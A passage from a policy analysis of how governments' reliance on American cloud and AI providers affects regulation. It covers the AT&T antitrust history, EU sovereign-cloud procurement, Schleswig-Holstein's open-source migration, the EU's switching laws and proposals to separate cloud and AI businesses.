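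Britain has taxed similar revenue at 2% since 2020 and kept the tax in its May 2025 trade deal with the United States. Exposure to American trade explains this difference from Canada better than purchases of American cloud services do. Only about a sixth of British goods exports go to the United States. If buying American cloud services made governments give up such taxes, Britain should have been at least as willing as Canada to do so.

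### The United States regulates its own suppliers

Amazon runs clouds for American intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, but the Federal Trade Commission still accused it of tricking people into subscribing to Prime. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which together exceed all the EU's DMA fines on Apple, Meta and Google.

The courts have shown more restraint in the Google cases. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He barred exclusive deals to distribute Google's search engine or its Gemini AI app and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He still let Google pay companies such as Apple to place its search engine on their devices, because a ban could hurt those companies and their customers. In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had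 illegally monopolised two markets for online advertising technology. The Justice Department asked for the sale of Google's advertising exchange, where publishers auction space on their pages. At closing arguments that November, Brinkema worried that a sale would take too long.

Prosecutors had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. They dropped this demand in March 2025, saying it could have unintended consequences for a changing industry, and instead asked for advance notice of future investments. Google therefore kept a large stake in a frontier developer that also buys its cloud services. Concern about AI investment explains the prosecutors' decision better than federal cloud contracts do, since selling the shares would not have interrupted any government service.

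Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but the executive branch has gained considerable control over it. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that this is not a licence. Yet the government blocked two Anthropic models days after their release that month, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the result a de facto licensing system. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

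A secret system can stop a dangerous model quickly, but outsiders can't tell whether the government treats friendly and unfriendly companies alike. A developer that also sells to the government may find it hard to know whether a request is about safety or its next contract.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three more formal systems that members of Congress have proposed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

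- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

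The last proposal would give public officials the kind of access that METR has only by agreement with Anthropic. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and developers can release several generations of models in that time. None of the three proposals is law, but they show that legislators in the country that relies most on these companies are willing to propose some of the strictest rules for them.

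### Three reasons for restraint

A government may treat a company leniently because it needs the company's services, because the company's home state is threatening that government, or because it wants the company to invest. Each reason requires a different remedy. A second cloud supplier would make a government less dependent on one company's services, but it would not protect Canada from tariffs or bring a data centre to Britain.

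| Decision | Dependence on the firm | Pressure from the home state | Wish for investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada withdraws its tax | No sign | Strong evidence from timing | Little sign |
| UK doesn't open cloud cases | Possible, but undocumented | Possible, but undocumented | Growth is a stated consideration |
| UK defers its AI bill | Some: access to models for testing | Some: wish to stay close to Washington | Some: press reports |
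| EU delays high-risk AI duties | No sign | Possible | Competitiveness is a stated aim |
| US drops demand that Google sell AI stakes | No sign | Does not apply | Some: fear of disrupting the AI industry |

Ireland shows how strongly a government can want investment. Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft have their European headquarters there. When the European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, the Irish government challenged the order in court, and lost in 2024. The government wanted to keep Ireland's reputation as a predictable place to invest; the dispute did not threaten any service used by Irish hospitals.

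Four governments are too few to separate these reasons statistically. If a researcher ranked them from most to least dependent and from weakest to strictest regulator, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance about 4% of the time, because four items have 24 possible orders. Testing three unrelated explanations this way raises the chance of at least one perfect match to about 12%. The rankings are also debatable. The United States could be ranked strictest because it can halt a model within hours, or weakest because it has no platform law.

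The explanations are also hard to separate, because governments that buy American clouds tend to be American allies, to trade heavily with the United States and to want American data centres. Changes within one country are more informative. In the case of Canada's tax, the trade threat was new that weekend, while the country's cloud contracts stayed the same. The 27 EU member states would offer more cases if they published comparable figures on cloud use and on their enforcement of the same European laws.

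### AT&T and the Pentagon, 1949 to 1956

The United States has twice had to decide whether to break up a company on which its armed forces depended. In the late 1940s, AT&T owned the Bell System, which controlled about 85% of local telephone facilities and 98% of long-distance ones. Federal and state agencies regulated its prices. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, supplied nearly all of the Bell companies' equipment. AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned Bell Labs, where researchers had just invented the transistor.

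Nobody regulated Western Electric's prices, which weakened regulators' control of telephone charges. If Western Electric sold a switchboard worth $100 to a Bell telephone company for $130, its owner, AT&T, gained $30 at once. The telephone company then counted $130 as its cost, and regulators let it recover the full amount from customers, plus a return.

On 14 January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide Western Electric into three competing manufacturers. In May President Truman asked AT&T to run Sandia, the laboratory that turned nuclear devices into usable bombs, calling it "an exceptional service in the national interest". AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, pointed out that the lawsuit sought to break up the organisation whose skills the government wanted. Western Electric nevertheless took over Sandia that November, without a fee. It also built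 Nike anti-aircraft missiles and, later, a chain of radar stations across the Arctic.

In 1952, during the Korean War, Defense Secretary Robert Lovett urged the Justice Department to postpone its case against AT&T because preparing for trial would take managers and engineers away from military work. After President Eisenhower took office in 1953, AT&T tried to have the case dismissed. Its general counsel met Attorney General Herbert Brownell at a resort in West Virginia that June. By the lawyer's own account, Brownell suggested that AT&T look for practices it could give up with "no real injury" to its business.

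The following month the new defence secretary, Charles Wilson, wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric from the Bell System would endanger military work. A congressional inquiry later found that AT&T had drafted the letter. In June 1954 the company sent the Justice Department a list of concessions it could accept, and the final settlement followed that list closely.

The decree of 24 January 1956 left AT&T intact but required it to license all its existing patents, nearly 8,000, to American companies without royalties, except for a few large firms with older licensing deals. AT&T could charge a reasonable fee for licenses to future patents. The decree also limited AT&T to regulated communications and government work. A House subcommittee under Emanuel Celler obtained the letters and memos behind the settlement, and its 1959 report called the decree "devoid of merit" as an antitrust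 remedy.

That judgment was too harsh on the patents. Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer tested the patents' effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). They matched Bell's patents with others of the same age and technology that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit, then counted later citations to each group in other companies' patents. They estimated that citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17% in the first five years, with young and small companies accounting for most of the increase.

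They found no such increase in telephone equipment, the market at issue in the lawsuit. Competitors could now copy Bell's designs, but the Bell companies still bought from Western Electric. Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, but the difference between industries is hard to explain unless competitors were shut out in this way. The military argument therefore helped AT&T keep control of its own market, while the public benefited in others.

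### The break-up

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974, after the company had obstructed others that wanted to attach their own equipment to its network or sell long-distance calls. The trial began in January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan became president. In March, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told a Senate committee that he had urged the Justice Department to drop the case. The Pentagon argued that it needed a single company to manage the national network in a crisis, especially a nuclear one, and that several companies would struggle to restore damaged lines together.

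This time the objection failed, partly by accident. Attorney General William French Smith had been a director of an AT&T subsidiary and stepped aside, as did his deputy, so the decision fell to William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division. Baxter promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". He wanted to separate the local telephone monopolies from businesses where competition was possible. As Steve Coll recounts in *The Deal of the Century* (1986), other cabinet members wanted to end the case, but Reagan didn't order Baxter to stop. Judge Harold Greene refused to pause the trial and ruled in September that the government's evidence was strong enough for the trial to continue.

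AT&T settled on 8 January 1982 and gave up its 22 local telephone companies on 1 January 1984. It shrank from about a million employees to 373,000. It kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and the long-distance network, and the settlement let it enter the computer business. The settlement also gave the Pentagon part of what it wanted by requiring the local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies.

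The same kind of military objection protected AT&T in the 1950s but not in the 1980s. AT&T depended less on goodwill in 1953, when the attorney general already wanted a settlement, than in 1981, when a judge had begun hearing witnesses and the official in charge wanted to win. The 1980s remedy also let AT&T keep its manufacturing arm, which had been the Pentagon's main concern in 1953. Two decisions about one company can't show which difference mattered most.

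### What carries over from AT&T

AT&T persuaded one part of the government to argue its case to another, without threatening to stop making missiles. The proof came from letters that Congress obtained years later. If a health ministry or an army now asks a competition agency to spare its cloud supplier, the public record may show only that no investigation was opened. Influence also depends on who has the authority to decide, since Weinberger could object but couldn't overrule Baxter or Greene.

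Going by the patent result, laws that make companies share data or open their systems may help newcomers in markets the large firm doesn't control, but do little where that firm can still favour its own products. Cheaper data transfers, for example, could help a start-up that builds AI tools on several clouds more than they help a small cloud provider. The comparison is loose, because computing capacity, unlike a patent, can't be copied at no cost.

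Today's firms are easier to constrain than AT&T was, for several reasons. The Pentagon had no alternative to AT&T's telephone network, but it now has four cloud suppliers and several AI developers. It has also become less protective of its suppliers. It defended AT&T in 1953 and 1981, but in 2026 it tried to exclude Anthropic from all defence work.

For other governments, the most important difference is that AT&T was a domestic company. Its wires, factories and laboratories were in the United States, and an American court could order it to divide them. The Pentagon feared that the network would work badly after a break-up, but AT&T could not move it abroad, and no foreign state could order AT&T to disconnect Washington. A British or Canadian regulator can set conditions for AWS or Microsoft to do business in its own market, but a foreign court can't realistically split up the American parent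 company, and the United States may respond with tariffs.

The American antitrust case settled by the 1956 decree affected Canada, which had no say in the settlement. Western Electric owned a large minority stake in Northern Electric, which made most of Canada's telephone equipment and relied on Western Electric's designs. After the decree, Western Electric sold most of the stake to Bell Canada, and Northern Electric lost its easy access to American technology. It set up its own research laboratory and eventually became Nortel, one of the world's largest makers of telephone equipment.

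## Results of attempts to reduce dependence

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided in 2024 to replace all its Microsoft products. By autumn 2026 most of its staff had new office and email programs, but the move away from Windows was still at an early stage. Other governments have signed contracts with European cloud providers, passed laws against switching charges or planned public data centres. Under the illustrative decision rule given earlier, a government would regulate only if it could replace its supplier within about 300 days, so the effect of each measure depends on how many days it cuts from the replacement time.

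Suppose the agency in the illustrative migration budget has to leave its cloud provider. It can copy data and retrain staff while it completes these steps:

| Step | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a competition and sign a contract | 180 days | 0, if a contract already exists |
| Get security approval | 60 days | 60 days |
| Rewrite and test applications tied to the old provider | 300 days | 60, if they already run elsewhere |
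| Total | 540 days | 120 days |

A ready contract alone would cut the total to 360 days, which is still too slow. Portable applications alone would cut it to 300.

### Buying from European clouds

In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids to supply cloud services to the EU's own institutions. It graded bidders on eight subjects, including ownership, exposure to foreign law, control of data and the origin of hardware and software. The Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* explains the grades, which run from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4 (complete EU control). A bidder's overall grade is its lowest in any subject. The Commission required at least SEAL-2 and used a separate points score to compare the bidders that reached it.

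In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years, according to its *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026). Three winners reached SEAL-3 on the Commission's sovereignty scale: the French company Scaleway, Germany's StackIT, and a partnership of Post Telecom, OVHcloud and Clever Cloud. The fourth, a group led by Belgium's Proximus, reached SEAL-2 and uses services from S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud.

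The Commission overstates the protection SEAL-3 services offer when it describes them as immune from supply disruption by parties outside the EU. It acknowledges in its guidance that SEAL-4 is out of reach for now because chips and other hardware come from abroad. During an embargo, a SEAL-3 provider could keep its existing machines running but would struggle to replace or add to them. The grades also rely heavily on what bidders declare about themselves, which the Commission found laborious to check.

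The Dutch government signed an agreement with StackIT the same month. According to Digital Government's *Government secures deal with cloud platform STACKIT* (2026), StackIT must store data within the European Economic Area and allow government audits, and public bodies can end their contracts if a company from outside the area takes over StackIT. No public body has to use StackIT or spend a minimum amount. DutchNews.nl's *Government turns to German cloud provider to cut US reliance* (2026) reports that equivalent agreements with Google, Microsoft and Amazon remain in place and that American companies host most government systems.

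The takeover clause addresses the risk that an American company will buy a European supplier a few years after a ministry chooses it. Solvinity, a Dutch company, ran the system that most residents use to log in to tax and health services. When the American company Kyndryl moved to buy it, an adviser at the government's digital agency warned that the sale would put information about everyone in the Netherlands within reach of American authorities.

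In Germany, the IT company Bechtle won an agreement worth up to €250 million to supply federal, state and local bodies with services from several clouds. Like the Dutch and EU contracts, the agreement could save much of the 180 days an agency would otherwise spend choosing a supplier. It would not shorten the 300 days of rewriting, and an agency that never uses its second supplier won't know how long a move takes until it has to make one.

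### What a "sovereign" American cloud protects

American providers also offer "sovereign" clouds to European governments. Amazon opened one in Brandenburg in January 2026, with European staff and data centres separate from the rest of its cloud, but Amazon still owns it. S3NS works differently, because European companies operate Google's technology. The protection depends on which arrangement a government buys:

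| Risk | American owner, European data centres | European operator, American technology | European operator, mostly its own technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| US authorities demand data | The owner may have to comply | Much lower, if the American company has no access | Low |
| Foreign engineers look at data | Depends on the provider's controls | European staff control access | European staff control access |
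| Washington orders the supplier to stop | The service could stop | The service continues without updates | The service continues, but new chips may not arrive |

Encryption helps if only the customer holds the keys, because the provider then cannot read the data it stores. But a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory while they process it, but the customer then has to trust the chip maker, which is usually another American company. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director to guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

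The loss of updates is a more serious weakness in arrangements such as S3NS. The Commission's guidance for SEAL-2 allows a service to keep running without security patches if the American company cuts off the underlying technology. Attackers would then look for flaws that nobody can fix, helped by AI models that are good at finding them. Nobody has established how many weeks a ministry might remain safe.

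This is still a real improvement on an immediate shutdown. If the cloud kept running safely for 120 days, a prepared agency could move in time and lose almost nothing, while an unprepared one would still face 420 days of disruption. A sovereign cloud gives an agency more time to move but doesn't make the move any faster. The move can even take longer if developers feel safe enough to build more applications around Google's or Amazon's own tools.

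### Replacing Microsoft's office software

Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft's products with open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, change and run. If the company that maintains such a program raises its price or leaves the market, the state can hire another to maintain the same code. A German parliamentary research service concluded in July 2026 that public bodies may require open-source software in tenders if they have an objective reason, according to *Microsoft-Lizenzen, Kostendruck, Open-Source-Strategie*.

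The state began with office programs. heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft* reports that almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration have switched to LibreOffice. Moving email from Microsoft's Exchange and Outlook was harder. The Irish Times' *Inside the German state trying to break free from Microsoft* (2026) reports that the move involved 44,000 accounts and about 110 million messages and calendar entries. The first 29,000 accounts moved without trouble. Then messages began arriving in the wrong inboxes, and some judges and police officers received none at all. A court director said staff went back to the telephone and fax.

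A wrongly configured component in the state's data centre, not the new email software, delayed the migration by almost three weeks. The state had months to prepare and could postpone moving the remaining accounts. The fault therefore suggests that a hurried migration during a crisis could go badly even if the replacement software works well.

The move away from Windows is taking longer. In September 2026, more than 200 employees of the state chancellery were using Linux, an open-source operating system, while about 20 workplaces there still needed Windows for specialised programs (Hardwareluxx's *Kein Windows mehr*). ilsoftware.it's *Germania prepara una migrazione da 30.000 PC da Microsoft a Linux* reports that more than 100 procedures across the administration that were built with Microsoft's Access database still needed work in July. These small programs hold up the move, as the 15 applications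 do in the illustrative agency.

The state estimates that it saves about €15 million a year on Microsoft licences, against a one-off cost of €9 million in 2026. But The Irish Times reports that much of the saving goes to the mostly German companies that install and adapt the new software, which Schrödter, the minister in charge, presents as reinvestment in local expertise. Nobody has independently checked the net saving.

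Even small delays in staff's work could outweigh the savings on licences. Spread over about 30,000 workplaces, the €15 million saved is €500 each, which pays for 12.5 hours of work a year if an hour costs €40. A local police union leader estimates that officers lose two or three hours a week to shortcomings in the new software, which would use up the €500 in about five weeks. That estimate comes from a critic and covers only the police, who may have unusual needs.

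Staff opinion is divided. ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reports that 49% of employees surveyed saw the state administration's move to open-source software positively. t3n's *So viele der Beschäftigten sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reports that about 2,700 people took part and that four companies that sell open-source software paid for the study.

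Such projects can also be reversed. Munich spent 13 years moving from Windows to Linux but gave up in 2017 after technical problems and a loss of political support. Austria's armed forces have since abandoned Microsoft Office, and Denmark has announced similar plans. If Schleswig-Holstein finishes, it should be able to change most of its software suppliers much faster, because its files and programs will no longer depend on one company. No other measure tried so far does as much to address the rewriting stage. But the state has already needed more than two years of calm, planned work, so a government can't wait until a supplier threatens to leave before starting such a project.

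### Laws that make switching cheaper

The EU's Data Act has applied to cloud providers since September 2025. A provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and must normally complete the handover within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. Providers of basic computing services must help the customer get comparable results from the new service. Providers of more complex software must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format.

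From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, including for moving data out. The change is limited because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all dropped such fees in 2024 for customers who leave completely. Providers can also still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, and pass on the cost of transferring data between two clouds that a customer uses at the same time.

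The ban would barely reduce the cost of the illustrative migration and would not shorten it. Copying the agency's 2 million gigabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes about 19 days, and the agency can do that while its engineers rewrite applications. The duties on open interfaces and common formats could eventually help more, because they affect how much rewriting is needed.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) would add further duties if the Commission designates AWS and Azure, which together have 55% of the European cloud market according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Some of the duties that already bind other gatekeepers would clearly be useful to cloud customers:

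- A gatekeeper may not impose disproportionate conditions for ending a contract, which could limit penalties that the Data Act allows.
- It may not use business customers' private data to compete with them. This would protect an AI developer whose cloud provider also makes models.
- It must give customers continuous access to the data they generate.

Other parts of the DMA fit cloud computing badly. Its main interoperability duties cover operating systems, virtual assistants and messaging, so they would not make an application written for Azure run on AWS. It also restricts tying one core platform service to another, but office software is not on the list of core platform services. Microsoft could therefore argue that the restriction does not cover the higher prices it charges for running its software on competitors' clouds. The Commission's separate investigation of the DMA and cloud computing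 could lead to duties that suit cloud computing better.

### Public computing and open-weight models

A government can switch suppliers only if another supplier has computing capacity available. The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) in June 2026, partly to expand that capacity. The aim is to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years at a cost of about €200 billion, most of it private money, according to Mondaq's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives With New Energy Obligations*. Data centres that use European chips or less energy could get faster grid connections.

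CADA would also sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. Level 1 requires providers to process data in the EU, while level 3 requires European ownership and control, though the Commission could recognise some foreign providers (Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers For Software*). Level 4 allows no foreign interference, and the Commission thinks only 1% of public services need it. Member states would assess the risks and decide which level each service needs (Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*).

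The European Parliament's two lead members on CADA published a draft report in November 2026. They fear that governments and providers will seek out the easiest label, and want accredited auditors to apply one European standard, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). They would also extend the assessments to critical activities of private companies in sectors such as energy and health, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. A committee is due to vote in mid-March 2027 and the whole Parliament in April. Parliament must then agree on a text with the member states, and the Commission hopes to finish by the end of 2027.

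The EU also plans AI "gigafactories", public-private data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The formal call for bids opened on 30 July 2026 and is meant to raise €20 billion, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). The hyperscalers' figures below come from Fortune's reporting in October 2026.

| Programme or company | Planned spending | Period |
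|---|---|---|
| Commission's four cloud contracts | Up to €180 million | Six years |
| AI gigafactories | €20 billion | Several years |
| Tripling EU data centre capacity | About €200 billion | Five to seven years |
| Amazon | About $220 billion | 2026 |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | 2026 |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | 2026 |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | 2026 |

Tripling the EU's data centre capacity would cost about $228 billion, roughly what Amazon alone plans to spend in 2026. The €20 billion for gigafactories is about 3% of the four companies' combined spending for that year. American companies may also build many of the new European data centres, since the draft report proposes attracting foreign investment, and ownership of Europe's capacity would then stay much as it is now.

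However, a government does not need a provider as large as Amazon to keep its own services running. The British government's whole bill for computing and storage is only about £1 billion a year, so a far smaller provider could host its most important systems. Training a frontier model requires much greater scale. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, equivalent to roughly 0.03% of the AI computing that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. The government wants to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Britain's public AI computers mainly serve researchers, and the gigafactories will mainly serve AI developers, so a tax office could not simply move its systems onto them if its cloud provider left.

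Public computers are more useful when combined with open-weight models. Schleswig-Holstein is connecting its new software to Meta's Llama and plans to use models from France's Mistral. Swiss public universities trained their own model, Apertus, on a public supercomputer and released it in September 2025, though it is far less capable than frontier models.

Replacing a model is usually easier than replacing a database, because every language model takes in text and produces text. An agency that has tested a downloaded model in advance could switch to it within days if it accepted somewhat worse answers. This is probably the cheapest way to reduce dependence on an AI developer. But newer versions of a downloaded model may come with restrictions. Meta, for instance, does not license Llama 4 to companies and individuals based in the EU.

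### Separating the roles

The measures so far have not changed the structure of the large technology firms. No government has stopped one company from filling several roles, for example by making Google or Amazon choose between renting out computing power and developing AI models. American prosecutors came closest when they asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but they dropped the demand in 2025.

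Governments have separated businesses in other industries. A US law of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, to stop them favouring their own coal over a rival's. In 2019 India banned online marketplaces from hosting sellers in which they held shares. Amazon reduced its stake in the parent company of Cloudtail, one of its largest Indian sellers, to 24%, and Cloudtail went on selling through Amazon until 2022. A ban on ownership can be easy to get around if the companies keep close contractual ties, and cloud providers influence AI developers mainly through contracts.

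Britain tried a milder form of separation with BT, which owned most of the country's telephone lines and competed with companies that rented them. Since 2018 BT has run the lines through a legally separate company, Openreach, which has its own board and must treat all customers equally. A similar rule could require cloud providers to offer outside AI developers the same chips, at the same price and priority, as their own model teams. To enforce it, regulators would need to see how providers allocate chips internally.

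Separating cloud businesses from AI model developers need not waste computing power, since an independent developer can rent from the same data centres, as Anthropic does. It could still raise costs if chip designers and model developers work better in one company. If Google's cloud and its Gemini models became two companies, a ministry's records would stay on the same machines and in the same databases, so moving them to another supplier would take just as long. The benefit is that a cloud company that owned no models would have less to lose if a regulator asked it to cut off a dangerous one.

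Limits on investment have gone a little further, mostly for reasons other than reducing dependence. France's strictest cloud security certificate, SecNumCloud, caps any single non-EU shareholder's stake in a provider at 24%. Britain's competition authority reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, but closed all three cases because the deals did not qualify for investigation under merger law. A law that included non-voting shares and spending commitments would cover such deals, but it would also take money away from the independent developers that compete with the large technology firms' own models.

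American procurement rules have generally barred a contractor that writes the specifications for a purchase from then selling the product, with exceptions for companies that developed it. No comparable rule applies to the committee writing Europe's AI standards. A rule modeled on the American ones could bar a company's employees from editing a standard that the company's own government contracts will use. To avoid shutting out the whole AI industry, it could still allow the company to comment.

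### Higher prices, weaker security and new dependence

European services may cost more, though DutchNews.nl reports that in April it was unclear whether StackIT was cheaper or more expensive than its American competitors. Some extra cost could be worthwhile as insurance. In the illustrative case, preparation shortens the move from 540 days to 120, which at €20 million a day would save €8.4 billion if the supplier stopped service without warning. If the chance of that is 0.5% a year, the government should be willing to pay up to €42 million a year for preparation, but only up to €4.2 million if the chance is 0.05%.

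Critics of open-source security point to Log4j, a widely used open-source component with a flaw that went unnoticed until 2021. Hackers then exploited the flaw in more than a million attacks. Schleswig-Holstein's chief information officer, Sven Thomsen, admits that security has become more complicated because he must coordinate more than half a dozen suppliers instead of dealing with Microsoft. But he says he can hire anyone to test open code without asking its developer.

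Large American providers have had serious failures. In 2023 Chinese hackers read American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud, and a US government review blamed avoidable errors by the company. Smaller providers may have less protection against physical accidents. A fire destroyed an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg in 2021, and some customers without separate backups permanently lost their data. These cases don't show which kind of supplier is safer, but a government with working copies in two places would have coped better with the fire.

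Access to the best AI models is harder to replace. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that the act could push public bodies towards certified providers that cannot support serious AI work. A ministry can keep its records on a European cloud and still send less sensitive tasks, such as drafting and translation, to an American model. But people defending a hospital's network may have to give a model sensitive details of its weaknesses. A strict purchasing rule could make the hospital less safe if it left defenders with weaker models than attackers have. An American order like the one in June 2026 could have the same effect, so such bodies need both access to a frontier model and a tested substitute.

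American companies can fairly call European ownership rules protectionist, and the United States might respond with tariffs. But the Pentagon limits bids for its next cloud contract to hyperscalers based in the United States, and the European Commission accepted Google's technology in its own tender. Protection also doesn't guarantee strong suppliers. According to AI Now Institute figures cited by Raconteur, European providers' share of their home market fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020, while the EU was spending billions on cloud projects.

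Public money can also create a new dominant supplier. StackIT, which belongs to the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, the Schwarz Group, won both a Commission contract and the Dutch agreement in the same month. Dutch cloud companies complained that their government had not seriously consulted them first, which the government disputes (Techzine's *Dutch cloud sector sees government deal with Lidl as missed opportunity*). StackIT is subject to European law and has no motive to obey Washington, but it could still raise prices, fail or lobby. If ministries build their applications around services specific to StackIT, leaving it will take the same 300 days of rewriting.
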